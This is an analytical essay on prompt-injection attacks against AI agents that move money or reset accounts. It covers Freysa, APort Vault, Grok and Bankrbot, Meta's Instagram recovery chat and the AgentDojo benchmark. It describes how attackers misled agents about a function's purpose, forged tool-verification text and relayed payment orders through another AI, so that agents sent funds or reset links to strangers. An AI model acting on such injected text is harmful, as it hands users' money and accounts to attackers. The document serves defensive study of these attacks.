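According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, and the price rose by 0.78% with each message after that, doubling about every 89 messages, up to a limit of $4,500. The game added 70% of each fee to the prize pool, so every failed attempt made the next one more attractive. The 482nd message won the pool of $47,316.05. By then, 195 people had taken part and the price was close to $450.

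In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison (2024) describes the game as effectively a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. He is sceptical of such challenges when they depend on a hidden prompt, but here anyone could read the prompt and the source code. The prompt ended with "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances."

Some players posed as security auditors, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. The winner got the model to treat the approving function as a way of accepting money into the treasury. Freysa then used the function to approve what looked like a donation, and the software sent the whole pool to the winner, as the function was written to do.

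A more strongly worded rule might not have helped. The rule against sending money was still in the context, and the model could have followed it faithfully while being wrong about which function sent money. A model knows its functions only from their names and descriptions, which it reads in the same context as the attacker's message. The message could therefore mislead the model about what a function did without changing the function's code.

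### When the permitted action is the harm

Freysa's two functions were tightly restricted. Approval was a deterministic action with no free arguments. It always sent the whole pool to the author of the message, so the winner could not choose the amount or name another recipient. This limited the loss to the pool, but the whole pool was what players were trying to win.

The harm an attacker can do is limited by the worst action the agent is allowed to take, so shortening the list of actions helps only if it removes the dangerous ones. Freysa's players had to change a single yes-or-no decision. Their task would have been much the same if the developers had given the agent twenty more harmless functions.

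Many useful actions, like the shop's refunds, are harmful only in the wrong circumstances. In 2026, the job of Meta's recovery assistant was to reset account logins. A reset helps the account's owner if they asked for it and harms them if someone else did. The action is the same either way, so a list of permitted actions can't distinguish the two cases, and something else has to check the circumstances.

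Freysa was simpler, because no payout was ever correct. Ordinary code could have enforced the rule by refusing every transfer to a player, whatever the model decided, which would have been equivalent to removing the approving function. It would also have ruined the game, since players would have been paying for a chance at a prize nobody could win. The developers seem to have expected a winner. According to Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's code, the project's documentation includes a remark that well-meaning AI safety developers routinely break system prompts.

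A person could have made the final decision instead. In PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, Alexandr Sharilov, who runs the company CoinDataFlow, suggests requiring both AI systems and people to approve payments. A human approver who knew Freysa's rule would have rejected every payout, but code could have done that just as well. Human approval is more useful when some payouts are legitimate and the company has no record for code to check.

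### One success in 482

The Freysa game stopped at the first successful attempt, so its 482 attempts could not include more than one success. One success in 482, or about 0.2%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Freysa would fail.

Suppose every message had the same chance *p* of working, regardless of earlier ones. The chance that the first 481 would all fail is (1 − *p*)⁴⁸¹, and the chance of at least one success in 482 is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁸². Both are at least 2.5% for any *p* between roughly 0.005% and 0.76%, so the result is compatible with values of *p* that differ by a factor of almost 150.

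Even this calculation is generous, because the messages were not alike. The chat was public, so players could learn from earlier attempts, and Starlog reports that the model's context included at least ten previous messages. The rising price probably also discouraged casual attempts, since by the end a player needed a nearly 1% chance of winning to break even. The overall rate combines emotional appeals with a few carefully planned attacks, and would have been different with other players.

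The first game did not show how often the winning message would work if someone sent it again. The Block reported in *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* that a player won the second round, which had a pool of $12,920, in a similar way. This suggests that a weakness that takes hundreds of attempts to find may be easy to exploit afterwards.

If the true success rate had been exactly 1 in 482, an attacker who sent 1,000 independent messages would have had about an 87% chance of getting through at least once. Freysa's players had to pay for each attempt, but messages are free in most Slack and Discord channels.

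The game showed that a motivated crowd could get past an absolute rule in a public prompt. It is much weaker evidence about current models, because the game is now two years old and Starlog found no details of the model's configuration in the documentation.

### The same attacks with and without a check

A more recent contest allows a better comparison. Between March and August 2026, APort Technologies offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could make a simulated bank's payment agent send money where it shouldn't. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) then replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one condition, any transfer the model requested went through, while in the other, a deterministic check first compared the request with the bank's rules.

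Three of the contest's five levels allowed payments to some recipients but not to others. With the model alone, 140 of 76,842 runs at these levels sent money to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of 69,297 runs with the check in place. The check still let payments to permitted recipients through in 25,370 of those runs.

The failure rate for the models alone, about 0.18%, is coincidentally close to Freysa's 1 in 482. The total is misleading here too, because all 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions at these levels, and one session accounted for 67. In 112 of the 140 forbidden transfers, the attacker had included text made to look as if a tool had already verified the recipient. Freysa's winner also misled the model about a function, but about its purpose rather than whether it had already run. The forged text did not affect the check, which looked up the actual recipient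 on the actual list.

Five of the 14 models never made a forbidden transfer at these levels. But the attackers had written their messages for the contest's original agent, and nobody adapted them after a failure. No attack worked on more than five models. Changing models would probably have stopped a known attack without giving much protection against a new one.

Zero failures in 790 sessions also doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each session had a chance *p* of containing an attack that gets past the check, the chance of seeing none would be about e^(−790*p*). This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/790, or 0.38%, the upper limit that Uchibeke gives. The limit seems cautious for a program that only compares recipients, amounts and codes with fixed rules. The program would fail only if it had a bug or the rules had a wrong entry, and both are easier to find by inspection than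 by sending thousands of messages.

The contest's hardest level, whose rules allowed no payments, closely resembled Freysa with the missing check added. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) had earlier proposed checks of this kind before every tool call. Nobody won the level's $5,000 prize. In the replay, the models requested 9,385 transfers and the check denied them all. Without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs ended in a payment. The level's instructions told the models to call the transfer function and promised that a guard would intercept it, so this second figure shows what happens when a model relies on a missing guard, not how easily people can trick the models.

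Uchibeke's company makes the check, so it has an interest in the result, though it has released the data and the scoring code. Every message in the test came from someone trying to win the contest, not from an ordinary customer, so the test can't show how many legitimate payments the check would block. The check also leaves Freysa's problem unsolved for payments the rules allow, because it examined where the money went but not whether the person asking was entitled to have it sent. More than 25,000 runs still ended in a permitted payment, though many of those were the documented transfers that the bank's instructions asked for. If paying an approved recipient had been harmful, the check would still have allowed it.

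### A payment ordered by another AI

In May 2026, an agent lost money after acting on a message from another AI. People use the service Bankr to manage cryptocurrency by posting requests to its bot, Bankrbot, on the social network X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to people who mention it.

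Grok had acquired its money more or less by accident. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, a user asked Grok on 7 March 2025 to suggest a name for a new token that Bankrbot could create. The result was a token called DebtReliefBot (DRB). Trading in DRB earned fees for Grok's wallet, and Bankless reports that a user soon got Grok to hand over about 4 ether of those fees. Bankr responded by making its bot ignore Grok.

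That block was no longer in place on 4 May 2026, when an attacker posted a disguised payment instruction and got Grok to restate it. Grok replied publicly in plain English, asking Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB to the attacker's wallet, and Bankrbot did. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) puts the value at the time between $155,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts it at nearly $174,000.

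Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the funds had come back. At BeInCrypto's valuation, that left about $35,000 outstanding. Bankr said it would discuss the rest with DRB holders, some of whom disputed its account of the incident. A group called the DRB Task Force described it as theft and said the attacker had offered to return the money only after the community identified him. A blockchain transfer is final once the network accepts it, so recovery depended on this kind of pressure.

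### Genuine sender, borrowed words

Bankrbot identified the sender correctly. The post came from Grok's account, which owned the wallet. Comparing user IDs would therefore not have blocked this payment, although it would have stopped the person who took over Ash on Discord by posing as its owner.

Bankr explained that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet." This rule is reasonable for a person's account, but Grok replies to strangers, who can influence what it writes. Anyone who could get Grok to repeat an instruction could briefly issue commands as the wallet's owner.

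Each agent did something its developers allowed. Grok answered a post, and Bankrbot carried out a transfer requested by an account with a wallet. Grok's reply was harmful only because another agent acted on it, and Grok's developers did not control which agents did so. They may not have known about the wallet when Bankr created it.

An agent should treat a message from another agent as untrusted text unless the software can trace the request to someone with authority. David C's advice on privileges leads to the same conclusion. A reply that Grok writes for a stranger should carry no more authority than the stranger has, and this stranger had no right to spend Grok's tokens.

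### The missing permissions

The simplest missing check was a block on Grok. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent one AI from injecting instructions into another, but that the developers had lost this protection when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stricter block. An automated test that requested a transfer from Grok's account would have revealed the omission before the release.

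Blocking one account also does nothing about other chatbots that post on X, or about people who paste a stranger's text into their own posts. CryptoSlate argues that code outside the model should decide whether to allow each recipient and amount, and that the agent should ask for confirmation before it spends. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the payment unless the attacker's wallet was on it. A spending limit would have reduced the loss even if every other check had failed.

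Bankr's documentation already described several such controls, including a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients. Account owners can also turn off actions triggered by replies on X. But these controls are optional, so an owner has to turn them on, and Bankr said that nobody at xAI administered this wallet. The safe settings should probably be the default for wallets that the service creates automatically.

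BeInCrypto reports that before the attack, the attacker sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. This was another gap, because an outsider could expand the agent's powers by sending it a token. If the wallet's owner had been required to approve new powers before they took effect, the token alone would not have unlocked these functions, and a wallet without an active owner would have stayed restricted.

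Two weeks later, Bankr suffered a larger attack. On 19 May it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets, and it promised to reimburse all losses, according to MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). Yu Xian, who founded the security firm SlowMist, linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker. In remarks quoted by AMBCrypto (2026), he said the breach "seems like" an attack that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot, and he compared it with the earlier theft. Bankr's announcement did not give a cause. If he is right, restoring the block on Grok had not closed every route between the two agents.

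### Newer models and a list of recipients

Current models resist many attempts to misdirect a payment. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small test in which two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and a version of the smaller Haiku, each worked through ten tasks with a cryptocurrency wallet, six of which contained injected text. Most of the injections failed because the model ignored them or declined the task. Haiku reported that it had tried to follow two others, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the calls.

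Both models did follow false documentation that directed a deposit to the wrong address. A list of approved recipients blocked the transaction, as did the paper's own more elaborate guard. In a scripted version of the same attack, two variants of a language-model judge allowed it. The test had too few runs to give a reliable failure rate, and the researchers had told the agents they were working in a research environment, which may have made them more cautious. But the attacker's text can mislead a judge that reads it, just as it misled the agents. The list avoids this problem because it only compares addresses.

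### Paying for a broken promise

After a loss like Bankr's, a user has to rely on the company's goodwill or on finding the thief. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company running an agent deposit money in advance and promise, for example, that the agent will pay only approved recipients and stay below a fixed amount. The software records every tool call. If a user reports a violation, an independent verifier runs a program over the record, and the user receives compensation if the agent broke the promise. To check a payment like Bankrbot's, the program would need only the recipient and the amount, not what Grok said or how the attacker got Grok to say it.

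This creates an incentive much like Freysa's, because a user could deliberately trick the agent into breaking a promise and then claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep to its policy even under prompt injection. A company that relied on the model alone to keep its promises would in effect be offering a prize to anyone who could persuade the model to break one. The company would do better to enforce the same rules before each payment and keep the deposit for cases where the enforcement fails.

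In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the scheme detected at least one violation in only 63.6% of the runs that contained any. This rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. Without that change, much of the evidence about what a user had authorised existed only as ordinary conversation, which the checking program could not interpret.

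## Meta's account-recovery assistant, 2026

A company can usually check whether a password reset is going to the right person by looking up the email address on file for the account. In spring 2026, Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram sent reset links to addresses unconnected to the accounts. Meta said 20,225 people were affected.

### A chat window and a short list of actions

Meta previewed an AI support assistant in December 2025 and began a wide rollout on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. People describe a problem in ordinary language, and the assistant answers or acts for them. In its launch post, Meta (2026) listed the assistant's actions: reporting scams and impersonators, showing people why Meta had removed their posts and how to appeal, managing privacy settings, resetting passwords and updating profile settings. The list is much shorter than OpenClaw's or Claude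 Tag's, and most of it looks harmless.

Meta had also started to offer the assistant to people who couldn't log in, beginning with some cases in the US and Canada. This made resetting a password much riskier, because without a login the software can only use what a person types to identify their account, and a stranger can type the same thing.

Meta had a good reason to automate account recovery. Recovering an Instagram account could take weeks, according to a security blog that KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes. Isaac and Tan (2026) report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that Meta credits its automated support with a 30% rise last year in the number of people in the US and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

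Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, calls the tool involved "High Touch Support". Users locked out of Instagram could ask it to send a password-reset link to their email address.

### From 17 April to 31 May

The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

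Someone who was not logged in could name another person's account and give an email address of their own. The system sent a reset link to that address when it should have rejected the request. Attackers also disguised their location to appear near the account's owner, which apparently helped them avoid Instagram's automatic protections.

Once attackers had set a new password, they could log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with this protection, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Their statement and Meta's letter both contradict Android Authority's warning at the time that two-factor authentication was no real safeguard until Meta fixed the flaw. The second factor worked because it was a separate check at login that the recovery chat could not switch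 off.

In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users whose passwords the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta called this an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The total of 20,225 is presumably an upper bound too. Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw give a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached about 20,000 and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may explain some of the difference, since it would have kept attackers out even after they reset the password.

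Over about six weeks, 20,225 accounts is an average of around 450 a day. The daily number probably varied, because instructions spread on several Telegram channels only on 31 May. Still, the flaw went unnoticed for a long time even though Meta was looking for account takeovers. In its March post, Meta described another AI system that had prevented one by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who disguised their location would have left fewer signs for such a system to detect.

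Many of the attackers wanted short usernames, which sell for high prices. Others used the accounts for propaganda, posting pro-Iranian messages on the accounts of a senior US Space Force official and the Obama White House, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that the White House account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

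### Two explanations

The first reports described a chatbot that did whatever hackers asked. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* presented the incident as evidence that handing support to AI is extremely risky. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told KrebsOnSecurity that chatbots are as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Engin Kirda, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, said that scammers who used to target people were now targeting agents.

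Meta gave a different explanation in its letters to state attorneys general. It said that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly comparing the address the requester gave with the one on the account. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that some backend checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

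These explanations differ less than they seem to. If the bot's developers expected another program to reject wrong email addresses, the bot only had to pass the address on. Anyone watching it accept a stranger's address in the chat would still think it had been tricked.

The explanations differ on what the system did. In the hackers' video, the assistant linked a new email address to the account and sent a one-time code there, whereas Meta's letter mentions only a reset link. The technology site TechCrunch verified that the inbox in the video had received a code, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*. This confirms that the system sent a code to an outsider's address, but it doesn't show which part of the system was at fault.

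Meta's explanation fits the evidence well, because a missing comparison would let plain requests succeed thousands of times. But Meta also had an interest in clearing its AI of blame, since it had just introduced a customer-service agent for other businesses. It has not released the code, the logs or the assistant's instructions. If those instructions required the model to confirm who was asking and it did not, the model was also at fault.

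Even if Meta is right about the bug, it built a tool that took the address from the conversation and depended on one later check. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) similarly describes the chatbot as working inside a recovery process with too few safeguards.

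### Whether it was prompt injection

The experts Reuters consulted called the attack prompt injection. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified and advised companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in one step.

The experts' view is defensible under a broad definition of prompt injection, since Meta did not want strangers to receive reset links. But most prompt injection has to change how the model interprets its task. Freysa's winner, for example, had to mislead the model about what a function was for. The Instagram attackers asked for a service the assistant was meant to provide, and lied only about whose account it was.

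One way to test whether "prompt injection" is the right label is to imagine the incident without the model. If Meta had connected the same faulty code to a web form with fields for a username and an email address, the stranger would still have received the link, even though a form can't be persuaded. If Meta had kept the chatbot but the code had compared the addresses correctly, an attacker would have received nothing, even after fully convincing the model.

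If Meta has described the bug accurately, this was mainly an authorisation failure, meaning the software did not check whether the person was entitled to what they asked for. The assistant was a confused deputy, but an ordinary program with the same bug would have been one too.

The chatbot may still have made the mistake more likely. A typical reset form asks only for the account and sends the link to the address on file, so users can't enter a different one. In a conversation, they can say they have lost access to their old address and offer a new one, and a helpful assistant needs some way to respond.

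The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, he argues that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class." He considers chatbots too untrustworthy for this job. He wrote this on 4 June, the day before Meta sent its explanation to the states.

Schneier is right if the model decides who owns an account, because nobody can list all the ways to deceive it. But if code compares the requested address with the one on file, it rejects any request for a link to an unknown address, however the attacker phrases it. His objection is stronger when the company has no record that could establish who owns the account, as when someone has lost access to both their email and their phone.

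*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, suggests that failures like Meta's are common. It classifies seven of the eleven case studies from the Discord experiment with OpenClaw agents as failures of identity or authorisation. Two others involved resource exhaustion, and two had nothing to do with authorisation. The first category covers any case in which an agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something that no authorised person had requested, so it includes much of what other researchers call prompt injection. The count supports the case for the kind of product the paper proposes, but it also matches what happened on Discord.

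The label affects what a company tries to fix. If Meta had treated the incident only as prompt injection, it might have trained the model to be more suspicious or added a filter for manipulative messages. Either might have reduced takeovers, but an attacker who sounded like a genuine customer could still have taken over an account.

### An address that the requester could choose

Sending a reset link is a deterministic action. Given an account *u* and an email address *e*, ordinary code creates a link for *u* and sends it to *e*. The code can do this correctly every time and still give accounts away, because the harm depends on how *u* and *e* are related. If *E*(*u*) is the set of addresses on file for the account, the software should send the link only when

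*e* ∈ *E*(*u*).

With this rule, the worst an attacker can do with the action is send the owner unrequested reset emails, a nuisance that a limit on the number of requests would reduce. Without the rule, the worst an attacker can do is take over any account that lacks two-factor authentication, even though the list of permitted actions is the same.

An even safer design would have code look up the address, just as the shop's refund goes back to the original card. If an account had several addresses, the software could show them partly hidden and let the user pick one. No address would then come from outside, so a developer who forgot the comparison would not put anyone's account at risk.

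Other checks can be mistaken for authorisation. The attacker's address would have passed a format test. The one-time code in the hackers' video proved only that the person in the chat could read mail at the new address. Attackers can read their own mail, so the code was not evidence of who owned the Instagram account. Location was also weak evidence, because attackers could fake it.

It also matters where the check is. Meta promised to repair the authentication check "in the Instagram recovery entry point", which suggests that each route into account recovery may have had its own check. If so, developers had to remember to add one to every new route, such as the chat. Putting the check inside the function that sends the link would protect every route, including any that Meta adds later.

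The rule turns away people who can no longer read mail at any address on file, and they may need recovery most. For them, the company needs some other proof of ownership, such as a code sent to a phone number already on the account. It could also email the old address and wait a few days before making the change, so the real owner has time to object. Recovery would then be slow, but much harder to exploit than a chat that replies within seconds.

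### What Meta changed

According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every reset link it had produced. Meta also made all potentially affected accounts pass a security checkpoint before anyone could use them, and told their users to set new passwords through verified channels. According to Maine's listing, Meta notified users on 19 June.

It is unclear whether the attacks stopped immediately. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day, according to The Next Web, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Some of these users may have only just noticed an earlier takeover, and people selling stolen usernames had reason to exaggerate. But this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*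 also mentioned reports of continuing attacks.

Meta promised to make the system check email addresses against existing account information before it brought the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It continued to use automated support more generally. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, called "IG Forgot Password Chat". If other routes relied on similar code, Meta took a risk by leaving them open before it finished the review.

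Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of the recovery tool. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page that was still online after the incident, advertises password resets and help for people who are logged out, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. Its wording closely follows the March announcement, so the page is weak evidence that the tool has returned. In August, Meta (2026) extended a different AI assistant, which answers developers' questions about topics like business verification and permissions.

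## AgentDojo and its simulated Slack workspace

The account takeovers at Meta and the theft from Grok's wallet became public because they worked. Researchers can't use incidents like these to measure how often attacks fail, or how much a particular restriction would have helped, so they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on different agents. Much of the research on prompt injection uses the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. The benchmark simulates four settings, including a Slack workspace, and one of the defences they tested on it was a restricted list of tools.

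### User tasks and injected goals

Each setting has its own tools and invented data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as inviting a colleague, Dora, to Slack using the email address on her website. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a phishing link to another colleague, Alice. Before each test, the software places injected text where an outsider could have written it and the agent will read it while working on the user's task.

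The benchmark combines every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The Slack workspace has 21 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which makes 105 test cases. Adding the office suite, the bank and the travel agency gives

(21 × 5) + (40 × 6) + (16 × 9) + (20 × 7) = 629 cases.

After each run, ordinary code checks what the agent changed, for example whether Alice received the link. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the results, because injected text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

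AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately. It measures usefulness by the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. It measures security by the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Both scores are necessary because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. In the original tests, the model Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in only 1% of cases, but it completed just 25% of the user tasks even without an attack. It probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks because it wasn't capable enough to complete them.

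GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks, but it carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It completed almost as many user tasks as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded only 11% of the time.

### Why the Slack tasks were easier to attack

GPT-4o did worst in the Slack workspace, where 92% of attacks succeeded. The agent browses the web and posts in channels, and the injected text is on the web pages it reads. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the rate was high because the attackers controlled a large share of the text the tools returned. An attacker may have written an entire web page, whereas a malicious email usually sits in an inbox with many genuine ones.

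The attackers' goals may also have made a difference. Sending a colleague a link takes one step and looks like normal work in Slack. One goal in the travel agency required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did one but never both. The tests did not vary the goals and the share of attacker-controlled text separately, so it is unclear which mattered more.

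*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested newer models on 20 cases from each setting in June 2026, and Slack was still the most vulnerable. On Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, a plain instruction worked about 25% of the time in Slack and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the other two settings. The most successful attacks worked about 67% of the time in Slack. The researchers conclude that the Slack and bank tasks are inherently easier to exploit, since the difference appeared even with plain instructions.

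The overall attack success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Slack supplies 17% of AgentDojo's original cases but 25% of those Hofer and colleagues used, so part of any difference between the two overall rates may come from the choice of cases.

The simulated workspace also doesn't test whether an agent would take orders from a stranger or mistake an impostor for its owner, because the person giving the agent its task is always someone it should obey. In the live OpenClaw tests by Zhao and colleagues, plain requests from other group members succeeded every time. AgentDojo's Slack results are more relevant to an agent that takes instructions only from employees but reads pages written by outsiders.

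### Switching off the tools a task does not need

Debenedetti and colleagues tested several defences on GPT-4o, including one they call a tool filter. The model first reads the user's request and the full list of tools, then selects the tools the task needs. The software switches off the rest before the agent reads any outside data. If the user asks for a summary of their email, the model keeps only the tool for reading email. A malicious message in the inbox then can't make the agent send anything, because the agent no longer has a tool for that.

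The tool filter makes a new list of tools for each request, while an action selector has one fixed list of actions. An agent with the filter can therefore do many kinds of work across requests but only a few things within each one. The agent can also read results and react to them, because the filter, unlike plan-then-execute, does not fix the order of the tool calls.

| Defence on GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
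|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 27.8% | 67.3% |
| Detector that looks for injected text | about 8% | 21.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 56.3% |

The tool filter stopped most of the attacks, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack with the filter than without a defence. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the size of the effect, since it also gives attack success rates of 47.7% without a defence and 7.5% with the filter, but even those figures show a sixfold reduction. The detector stopped almost as many attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only about a fifth of its tasks.

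The filter worked well because many user tasks only require the agent to read something, while the attacker's goals require it to send or change something. A company could estimate the benefit for its own agent by counting how many ordinary requests need only read access. An agent that mostly answers questions would benefit a lot, much more than one that mostly sends messages.

### When the task needs the same tools

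In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. Suppose an employee asks the agent to read a web page and send a summary to a colleague. The filter has to allow the tools for reading pages and sending messages, so it would not prevent an attack in which text on the page gets the agent to send Alice the phishing link.

If the model always kept exactly the tools it needed, every successful attack would have to come from this 17%. The success rate within that group would then be about

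6.8% ÷ 17% = 40%.

This estimate is rough, because the model may sometimes have kept a tool it didn't need, which would have let some other attacks through. But 40% is not far below the 57.7% for an undefended agent. The filter seems to have prevented nearly all attacks that needed a missing tool, but to have given little protection against the rest.

The 17% is therefore more informative to a developer than the 6.8%. It depends on which tools the tasks and the attacks have in common, so a more persuasive attack would not raise it. But it also depends on the attackers' goals, and AgentDojo includes only 27. A real attacker who can't steal a file may settle for sending a phishing link, which is possible in almost any task that involves sending a message.

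The filter also works poorly when the tools a task needs can't be known in advance. If a user asks the agent to do whatever their manager has requested by email, the model can't know which tools it needs until it reads the email. So when it picks tools at the start, it must either keep many it may not need or fail at some of the requests.

The filter would have another weakness in a chat channel, where one conversation may include many requests. AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that without a reset, injected text could remain in the context until a later request enables the tool required for the attack. Starting each request with an empty context would prevent this, but the agent would lose track of the conversation. Like plan-then-execute, the filter also gives no protection when the request itself comes from a stranger.

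Some attacks need only the tools that the user's task already requires. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with injected text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. Similarly, if an attacker changed the address on Dora's website, the agent might invite the attacker to the company's Slack using the same tools the user wanted it to use. The researchers expect that preventing such attacks would require stricter isolation of untrusted data, and CaMeL's developers later tested one method of doing this on the same benchmark.

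### Personal data in the simulated bank

The overlap between tasks and attacks also appears in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025). AgentDojo's original data-theft tests covered only information in material the attacker could tamper with, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether injected text could make the bank's agent email out anything it had seen while working, including the customer's address and account balance.

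Across AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, attacks succeeded around 20% of the time against most models, and some of the built-in defences reduced that rate to zero. The researchers then tested a larger, more varied set of 48 tasks. The average success rate was lower, at about 15%, but none of AgentDojo's defences prevented every leak. Attacks succeeded most often on tasks that already involved extracting data or authorising something, because these closely resemble what the attacker wants the agent to do.

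Most models refused to reveal a password on its own but gave away other details, much as Jarvis did on Discord. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of the cases where the attacker did not ask for a password. The bank's software could protect those details by allowing the agent to email them only to the customer's address on file.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the injected text on GPT-4o with the same tasks and goals. Three succeeded in 3.7%, 5.4% and 5.7% of cases, and the fourth in 57.7%. If they had tested only the first three, GPT-4o would have seemed fairly secure. The average of the four would also be misleading, because an attacker who knew about the fourth would have no reason to use the others.

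The attacks in a benchmark stay the same, whereas an adaptive attacker can set up a copy of the defended agent, see which attempts fail and reword them. Developers tend to adjust a defence until the known attacks stop working, so a low success rate for those attacks partly measures how closely the defence fits them. Leading published defences, including filters that look for malicious text, have mostly done badly against people who adapt to them.

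AgentDojo's documentation describes testing a defence with only the default attacks as an unsuitable use of the benchmark. Repeating the user's request halved the attack success rate in the researchers' tests, but they doubt this defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

Hofer and colleagues measured how much the attacker's ability matters, using software that writes attacks and revises them automatically. Attacks developed on small open models succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5. When the software developed attacks against GPT-5 directly, a version meant to work across many tasks succeeded 0.4% of the time if the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote it and 4.7% if GPT-5 did. The target was the same, so the twelvefold increase came entirely from a better attacker. Today's attackers can use considerably stronger models than GPT-5.

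Rewording an attack can't restore a tool that the software has switched off. To get past the restriction, an attacker needs a different goal, a bug, or another tool with the same effect, like the shell that Ash used to wipe its email setup. A fixed test is therefore better evidence about a restriction than about a model's ability to recognise attacks, as long as the developer also looks for these other routes.

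### Rates for newer models

Models have become much harder to attack since 2024. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in about half of AgentDojo's cases, while GPT-5 did so in under 5% of the attempts by Hofer and colleagues. The two sets of cases differ, but the attacks on GPT-5 were more sophisticated, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare newer models, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 of them from six providers.

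Model developers publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 failed rarely when attackers wrote to it directly but more often when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-6 Sol showed the same pattern in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one direct attack in 10,000 and one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The indirect figure is more useful for judging an agent that mostly reads other people's text.

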